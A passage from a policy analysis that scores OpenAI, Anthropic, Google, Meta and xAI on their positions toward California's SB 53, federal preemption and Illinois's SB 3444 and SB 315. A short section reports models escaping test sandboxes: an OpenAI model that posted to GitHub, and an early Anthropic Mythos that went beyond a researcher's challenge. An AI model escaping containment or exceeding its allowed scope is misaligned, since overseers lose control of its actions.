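The law doesn't specify which safeguards a framework must contain or how much risk is acceptable. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The Attorney General can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, but nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it follows the framework. The law is therefore at level 1 on the bindingness scale.

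### What legislators removed

The bill was stricter in July, when an audit requirement put it at level 2. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Wiener agreed on 16 July to require annual outside audits from 2030. The committee compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had suggested that month in its proposal for a transparency law.

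By 5 September the audits were gone. In its second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this and the other cuts to opponents' concerns, without saying who had asked for each one. The July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations allows a partial reconstruction:

| Change between July and September | What the associations had asked for in July |
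|---|---|
| No outside audits | Nothing specific; the letter addressed the text before the committee added audits |
| The Attorney General can no longer redefine which developers the law covers | Limits on this power |
| Frameworks no longer need "specific detail" | More general disclosures |
| Misleading statements are allowed if made reasonably and in good faith | A penalty only for intentional or reckless falsehoods |
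| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Contractors kept out of the definition of "employee", but possibly protected under another label |
| Revenue threshold rises to $500 million | The opposite approach: rules based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size |

The legislature went further on contractors than the associations had asked. Anthropic had wanted contractors removed from SB 1047's whistleblower rules a year earlier, but the committee's analyses don't connect the company to this change.

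Descriptions of the penalty as a cut from $10 million to $1 million are right about the maximum but leave out the lower fines, most of which rose:

| Violation | July cap | Final cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no serious danger | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing with no serious danger, or unknowing with serious danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
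| Knowing, with serious danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The July version would also have given a company 30 days to correct a first, harmless mistake. The final law has no such grace period, though fines must depend on the severity of the violation. The associations complained in September that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million. The change was therefore a concession mainly to companies that might repeatedly and knowingly create serious danger.

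The lower cap was already in the bill three days before Anthropic endorsed it, so eWeek's figure of $10 million was out of date.

### What OpenAI asked for

FLI and Stein-Perlman differ in how they classify OpenAI's letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter is dated 11 August, when SB 53 still included the audits, but it never names the bill. OpenAI wanted California to accept either a signature on the EU Code or a federal safety agreement in place of the state's own requirements.

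OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models for capabilities that matter to national security. Its own proposal would have exempted it from California's requirements from the first day, including those to publish a framework, report incidents to the state and set up the anonymous channel for employees.

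The EU Code would have replaced only part of SB 53. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, notes that companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU rules but must publish them under SB 53. A federal testing agreement would have replaced even less, because it was voluntary and California could not have enforced it.

Lehane also warned against a liability regime that could push startups out of California, and asked the state to exempt smaller developers. These concerns fit SB 1047 better than SB 53, which created no new liability for harm caused by AI and whose main duties already applied only to companies with large revenues.

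OpenAI's concern about duplication was more reasonable. In a post presenting the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer. The final law addresses part of this problem by allowing California to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the law requires the federal standard to be at least substantially equivalent. A company that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law.

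The letter scores −1 on the stance scale. OpenAI did not ask Newsom to veto the bill, so −2 would be too low, but it went further than staying silent by requesting an exemption it could use immediately.

### The other positions

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, early enough to influence both the legislators and Newsom. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, noted that the legislature had to finish by that Friday, and the final vote came a day after that deadline. Anthropic's letter, which the committee reproduced, asked the legislature to pass the bill and requested no further changes. The endorsement scores +2, but for a level 1 bill.

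Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 implements "trust but verify" through disclosure. That was generous to the bill, since the experts had called independent assessment essential because developers alone can't fully understand their models' risks. Anthropic did not ask the legislature to restore the audits.

No other frontier developer appears on the committee's September list of supporters and opponents. Among trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet registered "oppose unless amended". The Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the July text contained no such threshold.

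The other associations had a better argument. They pointed out that small companies can build dangerous models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's experts had made the same point. But the associations were wrong to suggest that the bill exempted all developers with less than $500 million in revenue, because those above the computing threshold still have some duties. The bill does leave out dangerous models trained with computing power below that threshold.

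Google made no statement of its own about SB 53. Google and Meta both belong to CCIA, which opposed the bill, and neither company disavowed that opposition before the vote, so both score −1 for that period. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction only after it had passed.

| Developer | Date in 2025 | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 September | Endorsement | +2 |
| OpenAI | 11 August | Request for an exemption through other frameworks | −1 |
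| Google | No statement | Opposition through a trade association | −1 |
| Meta | After the vote on 13 September | Favourable remark | −1 before the vote, +1 after |
| xAI | No statement | Silence | 0 |

### Did Anthropic endorse only what it already did?

Anthropic's own letter supports this objection. In it, Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed.

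The estimates below are rough judgements, not measurements, of the extra work and legal exposure that SB 53 creates for each company. They are based on comparing the law's requirements with what each company had published by the time Newsom signed it.

| Developer | Existing practice | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework and detailed system cards | Low |
| OpenAI | Framework and system cards; the card for o3 and o4-mini said its models were close to a biological risk threshold | Low |
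| Google | Framework and model cards; the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed an early warning on cyberattacks | Low |
| Meta | Framework, but less control over models after an open release | Low to moderate |
| xAI | Framework published in August 2025, with an early reported breach | Moderate |

The xAI estimate depends partly on *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, in which Drew reported that company documents showed xAI had breached its safety policy with Grok Code Fast 1 soon after publishing the policy. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty under it, but a similar breach in 2026 could lead to a fine.

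All five companies also took on some duties that a published framework doesn't cover, such as the confidential reports on internal use. Meeting these duties probably requires a few staff and lawyers, a small cost for companies of this size.

The objection is therefore right that endorsing SB 53 required little sacrifice from Anthropic. But it would have required about as little from OpenAI and Google, and neither endorsed it, so the small sacrifice alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic may have cared more about the law, or it may have had more to gain from the publicity because customers and employees expect it to support safety rules. The endorsement is consistent with either explanation.

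Anthropic also replied that competition could tempt developers to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a law would prevent this. SB 53 only partly does. A developer can't stop publishing a framework, ignore the one it has published or mislead the public about it, but it can weaken the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

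If a company promises to stop training when a model passes a certain danger threshold, SB 53 makes it illegal to continue past that threshold unless the company first replaces the promise with a weaker one. FLI found that every developer of the five except xAI has weakened or voided a pledge of roughly this kind. SB 53 makes such changes public, which may deter some companies, but doesn't forbid them. Anthropic accepted a permanent duty to disclose its safety policy and remained free to change it.

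### Compliance since January 2026

Anthropic published its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and explains how the company would respond to an incident.

The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, an automated news summary, the group claimed that OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk but released it without the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't necessary in this case and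 told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. The allegation alone doesn't establish a violation, which depends on what the framework required for this model. If it required the missing safeguards, the release broke the law even if nobody was harmed. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and it is unclear whether his office investigated. The law also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because violations of them are harder to identify.

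The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the hack did not trigger any disclosure rule. KQED described another OpenAI model that escaped an isolated test environment and posted to GitHub. It also described an early version of Anthropic's Mythos that broke out when a researcher challenged it to, then went further than the challenge required.

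The July 2025 draft counted a loss of control as a critical incident if it caused death, injury or property damage. The final law leaves out property damage. Under the draft, OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if it damaged data or other property. The final law still covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and not if a test was designed to provoke it.

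OpenAI's attitude had changed by July 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training and pointed to its public support for the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That support came after the law had passed. The request is better evidence of a change in attitude than the praise, because the new duty could make OpenAI disclose more failures, but the company also had an unusually strong need to repair its reputation.

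Outsiders still can't tell how well developers are complying. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until January 2027. Developers may therefore have filed reports that the public hasn't seen.

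## The campaign to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While California's legislators were working on SB 53, OpenAI and Google were asking the federal government to stop states from enforcing laws like it. Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, and can replace them with a single federal law that is just as strict. But the main proposals of 2025 would have removed state duties without creating federal ones.

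The effect of overriding SB 53 would depend on whether Congress replaced it. If Congress imposed the same duties nationally, developers would still have to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the rule would stay at level 1 on the bindingness scale. Without a replacement, developers could abandon their frameworks without a penalty, which is level 0.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

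The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that specifically regulate AI. The House of Representatives included it in the budget bill it passed in May 2025, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, and New York from enforcing its RAISE Act, until 2035. It also covered much more than frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes and data privacy among the subjects of state AI bills, so a senator with no opinion on catastrophic risk could have had other reasons to vote against the moratorium.

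Supporters tried again later that year through the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. After that attempt also failed, President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

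On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. In the statement, the FTC argues that federal rules implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

None of these documents is a statute, so their legal effect is limited. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC wants stronger regulation, but OpenAI, which wanted preemption, had conceded much the same point in March 2025. It wrote in a footnote in its proposals to the White House that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress.

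The executive order can still discourage states, since a legislature may drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or keep its broadband money. Meanwhile, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom told a panel in May 2026 that preemption by Congress becomes harder as states adopt more laws that differ from one another, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### What the developers asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited advice on an AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Just Security listed federal preemption as one of the main themes in the submissions.

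OpenAI (2025) proposed a federal partnership that companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Members would keep the government informed about their models' risks and capabilities. In return they would get an easier route to government contracts, classified information about threats, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. By joining, a developer could thus have avoided a binding state safety law without accepting any binding duties in its place.

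OpenAI supported its request by citing the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That count overstates the problem, because most state AI bills have nothing to do with the security of frontier models. Almost six months before the request, Newsom had also vetoed the only bill OpenAI named in it.

Google wanted federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws, "especially for frontier AI development" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It did not propose a comparable federal law to replace them. It asked for a risk-based approach "based on existing regulations" (Axios, 2025).

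*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic publicised their submissions, but Meta did not. The government released all the submissions on 24 April. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* found that respondents wanted consistent rules in place of the state patchwork but differed on how to get them. Meta and two trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, supported preemption.

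Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the moratorium, according to two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei made the company's opposition public soon afterwards in a New York Times opinion article that called for a federal transparency standard instead.

| Developer | Position in 2025 | Score |
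|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed the moratorium | +2 |
| OpenAI | Preemption for companies in a voluntary federal partnership | −2 |
| Google | Preemption, with reliance on existing federal rules | −2 |
| Meta | Preemption | −2 |
| xAI | No recorded position on the moratorium | 0 |

The three companies scored −2 because each supported preempting state laws without replacing them with a federal law at least as binding. Meta's score is the least certain because less is known about the form of preemption it wanted.

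### Is Anthropic's position consistent?

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has said it prefers federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but the two companies disagree about what should happen until Congress acts.

A company that most wants a binding federal law may still have to choose between separate state laws and no binding law at all. The moratorium forced that choice. Anthropic preferred state laws to none, as it already had in its August 2024 letter to Newsom. OpenAI's submission implied the opposite preference, at least for laws on frontier models.

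Anthropic's position would become inconsistent if the company accepted a federal law weaker than the state laws it replaced. Anthropic's response to the moratorium could not show whether it would accept such a law, because the moratorium included no federal safety duties.

Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is better evidence of its sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53. It knew what SB 53 required and already did most of it. By opposing the moratorium, it irritated the White House and accepted the risk of ten years of state laws that nobody had written yet, possibly including the kinds of enforcement it had resisted in SB 1047.

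Albergotti gave two reasons to discount Anthropic's lobbying against the proposal. He thought opposing it might help Anthropic recruit researchers who would see the company as more principled, and that the lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference because the proposal already faced high hurdles. The 99 to 1 vote suggests that the Senate would have rejected the proposal without Anthropic's help. But Albergotti reported the lobbying a month before the vote, when Anthropic could not have known how lopsided it would be.

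### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, almost two years after recommending licensing or registration for powerful models. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process would be to America's chances in the AI race. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the transcript in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

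This answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice, because a licence is a form of prior approval. But Cruz had invited the answer by describing SB 1047, just before his question, as a model registration system that had been "overwhelmingly defeated". The bill had passed both houses before the veto, and its final text did not require prior approval.

Altman's other answers were less extreme. When the Democrat Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no. He said that "some policy is good" but that he had become more afraid it could go too far. He told the Republican Cynthia Lummis that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be "quite bad" and that he wanted a single light-touch federal framework.

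The Democrat Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set standards. Three said yes. Altman said he didn't think so, though it could be helpful. He later explained that the industry should work out its standards first, and then a government body could adopt them.

At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI regulation or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". He supported preemption in general but did not clearly endorse the moratorium. Brad Smith of Microsoft answered yes, though he wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and pre-release reviews.

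| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing or registration above a capability threshold | Voluntary federal partnership; prior approval "disastrous" |
| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models from a new regulator | Caution about pre-approval; a federal lead on reviews before release |
| Google | Updated rules from existing sectoral regulators | Existing regulations, and preemption of state rules |

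OpenAI's position changed the most. Google had never asked for licences, so it mainly added a request to override state laws. OpenAI and Microsoft changed how much they wanted the federal government to require, but their preference for federal over state rules was not a reversal, because both had already favoured a national regulator in 2023.

OpenAI's forecasts make its change of position harder to justify. Altman's 2023 proposal was aimed at the most capable models. In his prepared statement for the 2025 hearing, he said that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his own account, the models that had worried him were getting closer, yet he now wanted fewer controls on them. A ten-year moratorium starting in July 2025 would have lasted more than six years beyond the end of Trump's term.

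In written answers to senators after the hearing, OpenAI also emphasised voluntary arrangements. It called its partnership with the US AI Safety Institute a good model and said it remained committed to the safety promises it made in Seoul. Asked whether it still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under President Biden, it replied only that it continued to prioritise safe, secure and transparent development.

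### Three explanations for the change

The new administration is the most obvious explanation for OpenAI's retreat from federal licensing. Trump's officials had been dismantling or reshaping Biden's safety policies, and a company that wanted their help had reason not to ask for a licensing agency. OpenAI's submission opens with a quotation from Trump, cites Vice President Vance and calls its proposals "freedom-focused". The timing of the retreat also fits, and no state bill would have required it.

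OpenAI's opposition to state safety laws began before the Trump administration took office in 2025, so the administration can't have caused it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 and had asked the EU to lighten its draft AI Act two years earlier.

OpenAI's resistance in both cases fits another explanation, that companies support regulation in principle but resist it once someone drafts it. When Altman recommended licences in 2023, there was little risk that he would have to apply for one. By 2025 states were passing AI laws, and they had enacted about 100 the year before, according to Albergotti. The prospect of different rules in different states gave companies a genuine reason to want one federal law. Michael Intrator, whose company CoreWeave builds data centres for AI, told the hearing that a state's rules could prevent CoreWeave from making full use of an expensive investment there.

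Real bills are a better explanation for the demand for preemption than for Altman's new opposition to prior approval. SB 53 required much less of developers than a licence would have. If Altman still wanted federal licences and objected only to the patchwork of state laws, he could have told Cruz so.

OpenAI emphasised competition with China. Fortune (2025) noted that its proposals often mentioned China and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model in January. OpenAI warned that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It also argued that state laws could put American companies at a disadvantage because they are harder to enforce against Chinese companies.

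The enforcement point is reasonable, but the argument works better against licences than against disclosure. Lummis estimated at the hearing that the American lead was about six months. If a regulator took three months to approve each model, the delay could use up half that lead. Publishing a safety framework doesn't delay a release, and SB 53 requires no approval. OpenAI's executives also varied in how worried they sounded about DeepSeek. Two months after the submission, Cruz asked Altman how big a deal DeepSeek was, and he answered, "Not a huge deal."

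Anthropic faced the same administration, state bills and Chinese competitors but lobbied against the moratorium, so none of the three explanations is enough to make a frontier developer favour preemption without federal duties. They may have affected OpenAI more because it had different commercial plans or a greater need for the administration's goodwill. Altman's own explanation was that he had "learned more about how the world works", but he didn't say what he had learned.

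The most plausible account combines the first two explanations. State bills made binding rules a practical problem for OpenAI, and the new administration gave it a chance to remove them but was unreceptive to federal licences. China was a persuasive argument for both requests, but there is less evidence that it caused them. OpenAI later dropped its opposition to state safety laws too, and by July 2026 it was praising those of California, New York and Illinois.

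### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI challenged a state law in court instead of asking Congress to override it. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required developers and users of AI systems to guard against discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued to stop it, and the Justice Department joined the challenge.

The courts never ruled on either suit. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The lawsuits may have encouraged Colorado to weaken the law, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

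A lawsuit in a company's own name is stronger opposition than a letter from its trade association. With the Justice Department on its side, however, xAI ran little risk of offending the federal government. The suit is also weak evidence of xAI's attitude to catastrophic risk, which the Colorado act did not address. A company can object to a discrimination law and still support rules against AI-assisted biological weapons. xAI had drawn a similar distinction in Europe, where it signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice and rejected the rest. The suit therefore does not change xAI's score of 0 on the moratorium.

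The case also left the administration's legal theory untested. By late November 2026, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's proposed statement had led to a court ruling that overrode a state AI law. SB 53 would probably be harder to challenge on the FTC's theory than Colorado's act, because Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with.

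## Liability and audit bills in Illinois and California in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI backed two Illinois bills. SB 3444 would have protected developers from lawsuits over the largest disasters their models might cause. SB 315, now law, requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 315.

### The liability shield in SB 3444

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator from Chicago, filed SB 3444 on 4 February. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described it as an OpenAI initiative.

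People harmed by a company's carelessness can normally sue it for compensation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as SB 3444 was titled, would have removed that right for "critical harms". These were the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not have been liable if it:

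1. had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly
2. had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model
3. had published a report at release, summarizing its risk assessments and what it did about the risks

To qualify, a developer had to follow its protocol as well as publish it, though many summaries of the bill mention only publication. A developer that had written a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements of the EU Code of Practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI had asked California for much the same exemption in August 2025. All of the five developers except Meta had already signed the Code's safety chapter. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" rules would also have been enough, and SB 53 probably met that description. Illinois would therefore have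 given up its residents' right to sue in return for very little that the companies weren't already doing.

### One disaster with and without the shield

Suppose a developer's protocol requires a filter that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons. The developer installs the filter, publishes its report and releases the model. It has tested the filter only in English, which the protocol allows. A terrorist gets past the filter in another language and carries out an attack that seriously injures 100 people. A court finds that a reasonable developer would have tested other languages, and holds the developer liable for the full loss, which it values at $3 million per person.

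The shield reduces what the developer owes from $300 million to nothing, because the developer was careless but not reckless. Being reckless roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. The victims could still sue the terrorist, who is unlikely to be able to pay the full amount.

| People seriously injured | Developer pays without the shield | Developer pays with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | $297 million | $297 million |
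| 100 | $300 million | $0 |
| 1,000 | $3 billion | $0 |

The shield would have started at 100 victims, so the hundredth would have saved this developer $297 million.

The outcome could change if managers had released the model after an engineer warned them that the filter failed in other languages. A court might call that reckless, though the victims would have to prove what the managers knew. A developer would therefore have been safer in court if it had not looked too hard for weaknesses beyond those its protocol required it to check. OpenAI objected to this kind of incentive in the draft EU AI Act in 2022, pointing out that one clause rewarded companies for not looking for misuse.

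### Who wanted the shield

OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability, because developers can't foresee every misuse by strangers, and a single verdict after a catastrophe could bankrupt a company that had been fairly careful. But ordinary negligence law already protects companies that took reasonable care, so the bill's liability shield would have mattered mainly to companies that hadn't.

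Two law professors whom Munis interviewed criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent or recklessness is not a common legal standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" and complained that it offered near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. Weil was not a neutral observer, since he has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, but his complaint is consistent with the bill's text.

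Anthropic announced its opposition in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state and local governments, said transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was consistent with Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in 2024, when it asked legislators to weaken enforcement before a catastrophe but keep liability afterwards.

The bill's liability shield would have protected Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so Anthropic was acting against its own financial interest when it opposed the bill. It risked little, because experts already thought the bill unlikely to pass. If the shield were worth $50 million a year to Anthropic and its opposition made the bill one percentage point less likely to pass, the expected cost was $500,000 a year, and the good publicity might well have been worth at least that much.

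Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, by the Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen. The bill would have required large developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan and report serious incidents, and made them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This was a level 3 rule, but child safety rules cost the most for companies whose chatbots many children use, and Anthropic's support is weak evidence of its position on rules about catastrophic risk.

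SB 3444 never got a vote. The Senate extended its deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### What SB 315 requires

The day before, the Senate had passed SB 315, also sponsored by Edly-Allen, by 52 votes to 5. The bill had become an AI bill less than two weeks earlier, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, filed on 11 May, replaced its entire text. The House passed it 110 to 0, Capitol News Illinois reported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

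The Illinois law copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The larger difference is the annual audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in the negotiations over the RAISE Act.

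Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an audit works as follows:

1. The developer hires an auditor with relevant technical expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can insist that the auditor read material on its premises.
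3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

Those duties include publishing a safety framework, following it, reporting on new models and not making misleading statements about risk. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer kept its own promises, not whether they were good enough. If a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, an auditor can ask for the results. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes weaker wording, under which the company "may also solicit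 external expert input". A company can comply with this without consulting anyone.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The state would have trouble noticing leniency because the developer doesn't have to send it the unredacted report. But an auditor can look at evidence that outsiders never see. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's internal records, while the public had only the wording of the company's framework and its denial to go on.

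SB 315 is at level 2 on the bindingness scale, the first American state law on catastrophic risk from frontier models to get there.

### Penalties and the 2028 start

If a company skips the audit, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue. As with SB 53, a published finding that a company broke its promises would probably hurt it more than the fine.

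The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, but the Illinois General Assembly stated that the law doesn't limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law. The victims in the example above could still sue for negligence, and the developer could still owe $300 million.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators moved the start of these duties from 2027 to 2028 in the May amendments. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reported that the amendments drew on recommendations and requests from the emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but did not attribute the delay to any one of them. The practical argument for the delay is that the industry has few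 qualified auditors and no agreed method for auditing a safety framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the extra time to help with both.

The delay also made the bill easier to endorse. A company that supported it in May 2026 would not face an audit for at least 19 months, and Congress might override the requirement before then.

### Positions on SB 315

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. They must have done so between 11 May, the date of the AI text, and 22 May, when Schweikert reported the testimony. Both testified early enough to influence the House, and nothing suggests that one company was following the other.

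NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, arguing that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet told a Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That would be a strong objection if auditors had to decide how much risk is acceptable, but checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is closer to ordinary auditing. The phrase "substantially complied" still leaves room for judgement.

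John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that the bill's first version would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Legislators then added the requirements for competence and independence.

Only companies that train a frontier model and earn more than $500 million a year have to pay for audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and smaller AI companies, nevertheless called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. His warning that small companies could become "frontier developers" by adapting a large open model was better founded, since the law counts the computing power used in the original training. Such a company would not need an audit, but it would have to publish basic information about its model and report incidents.

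Google, Meta and xAI have no known positions of their own. Google and Meta belong to CCIA, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights names only Anthropic and OpenAI as exceptions to the technology lobby's opposition, so Google and Meta score −1, with the usual caution about inferring a company's position from its trade association's. A liability shield removes a binding rule, so support for SB 3444 scores as negative in the table below and opposition as positive, as with preemption.

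| Developer | SB 3444 (liability shield) | SB 315 (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +2: opposed it | +2: testified for it |
| OpenAI | −2: backed it | +2: testified for it |
| Google | 0: no known position | −1: opposition through a trade association |
| Meta | 0: no known position | −1: opposition through a trade association |
| xAI | 0: no known position | 0: no known position |

Anthropic's +2 for SB 315 would be less impressive if the company had asked for the audits to be postponed, but the postponement did not change the bill's level. Its endorsement of SB 315 was more significant than its endorsement of SB 53, because SB 315 kept its audits.

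The audits would probably be a moderate added burden for OpenAI and xAI, which had both faced claims that they broke their own safety policies. The burden would be smaller for a developer with a cleaner record and a vaguer safety framework.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California's legislature also considered outside checks on AI, in SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a plan for a state register of AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models as meeting safety standards. The developer of a certified model would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

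The meaning of an endorsement of SB 813 would depend on whether the bill includes that defence. Without it, certification would leave liability unchanged and add a check on developers, as SB 315 does. If certified companies got a defence in court, the bill would be more like SB 3444, although developers would at least have to satisfy an outside body before getting any protection.

### Reverse federalism

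In July 2026 Lehane explained the strategy behind OpenAI's support for state laws. Under this strategy, which the company calls "reverse federalism", states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard that Congress can build on. He asked states to copy three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that adding much more would be "policy creep". He also said states should leave national security risks and highly technical model reviews to federal experts.

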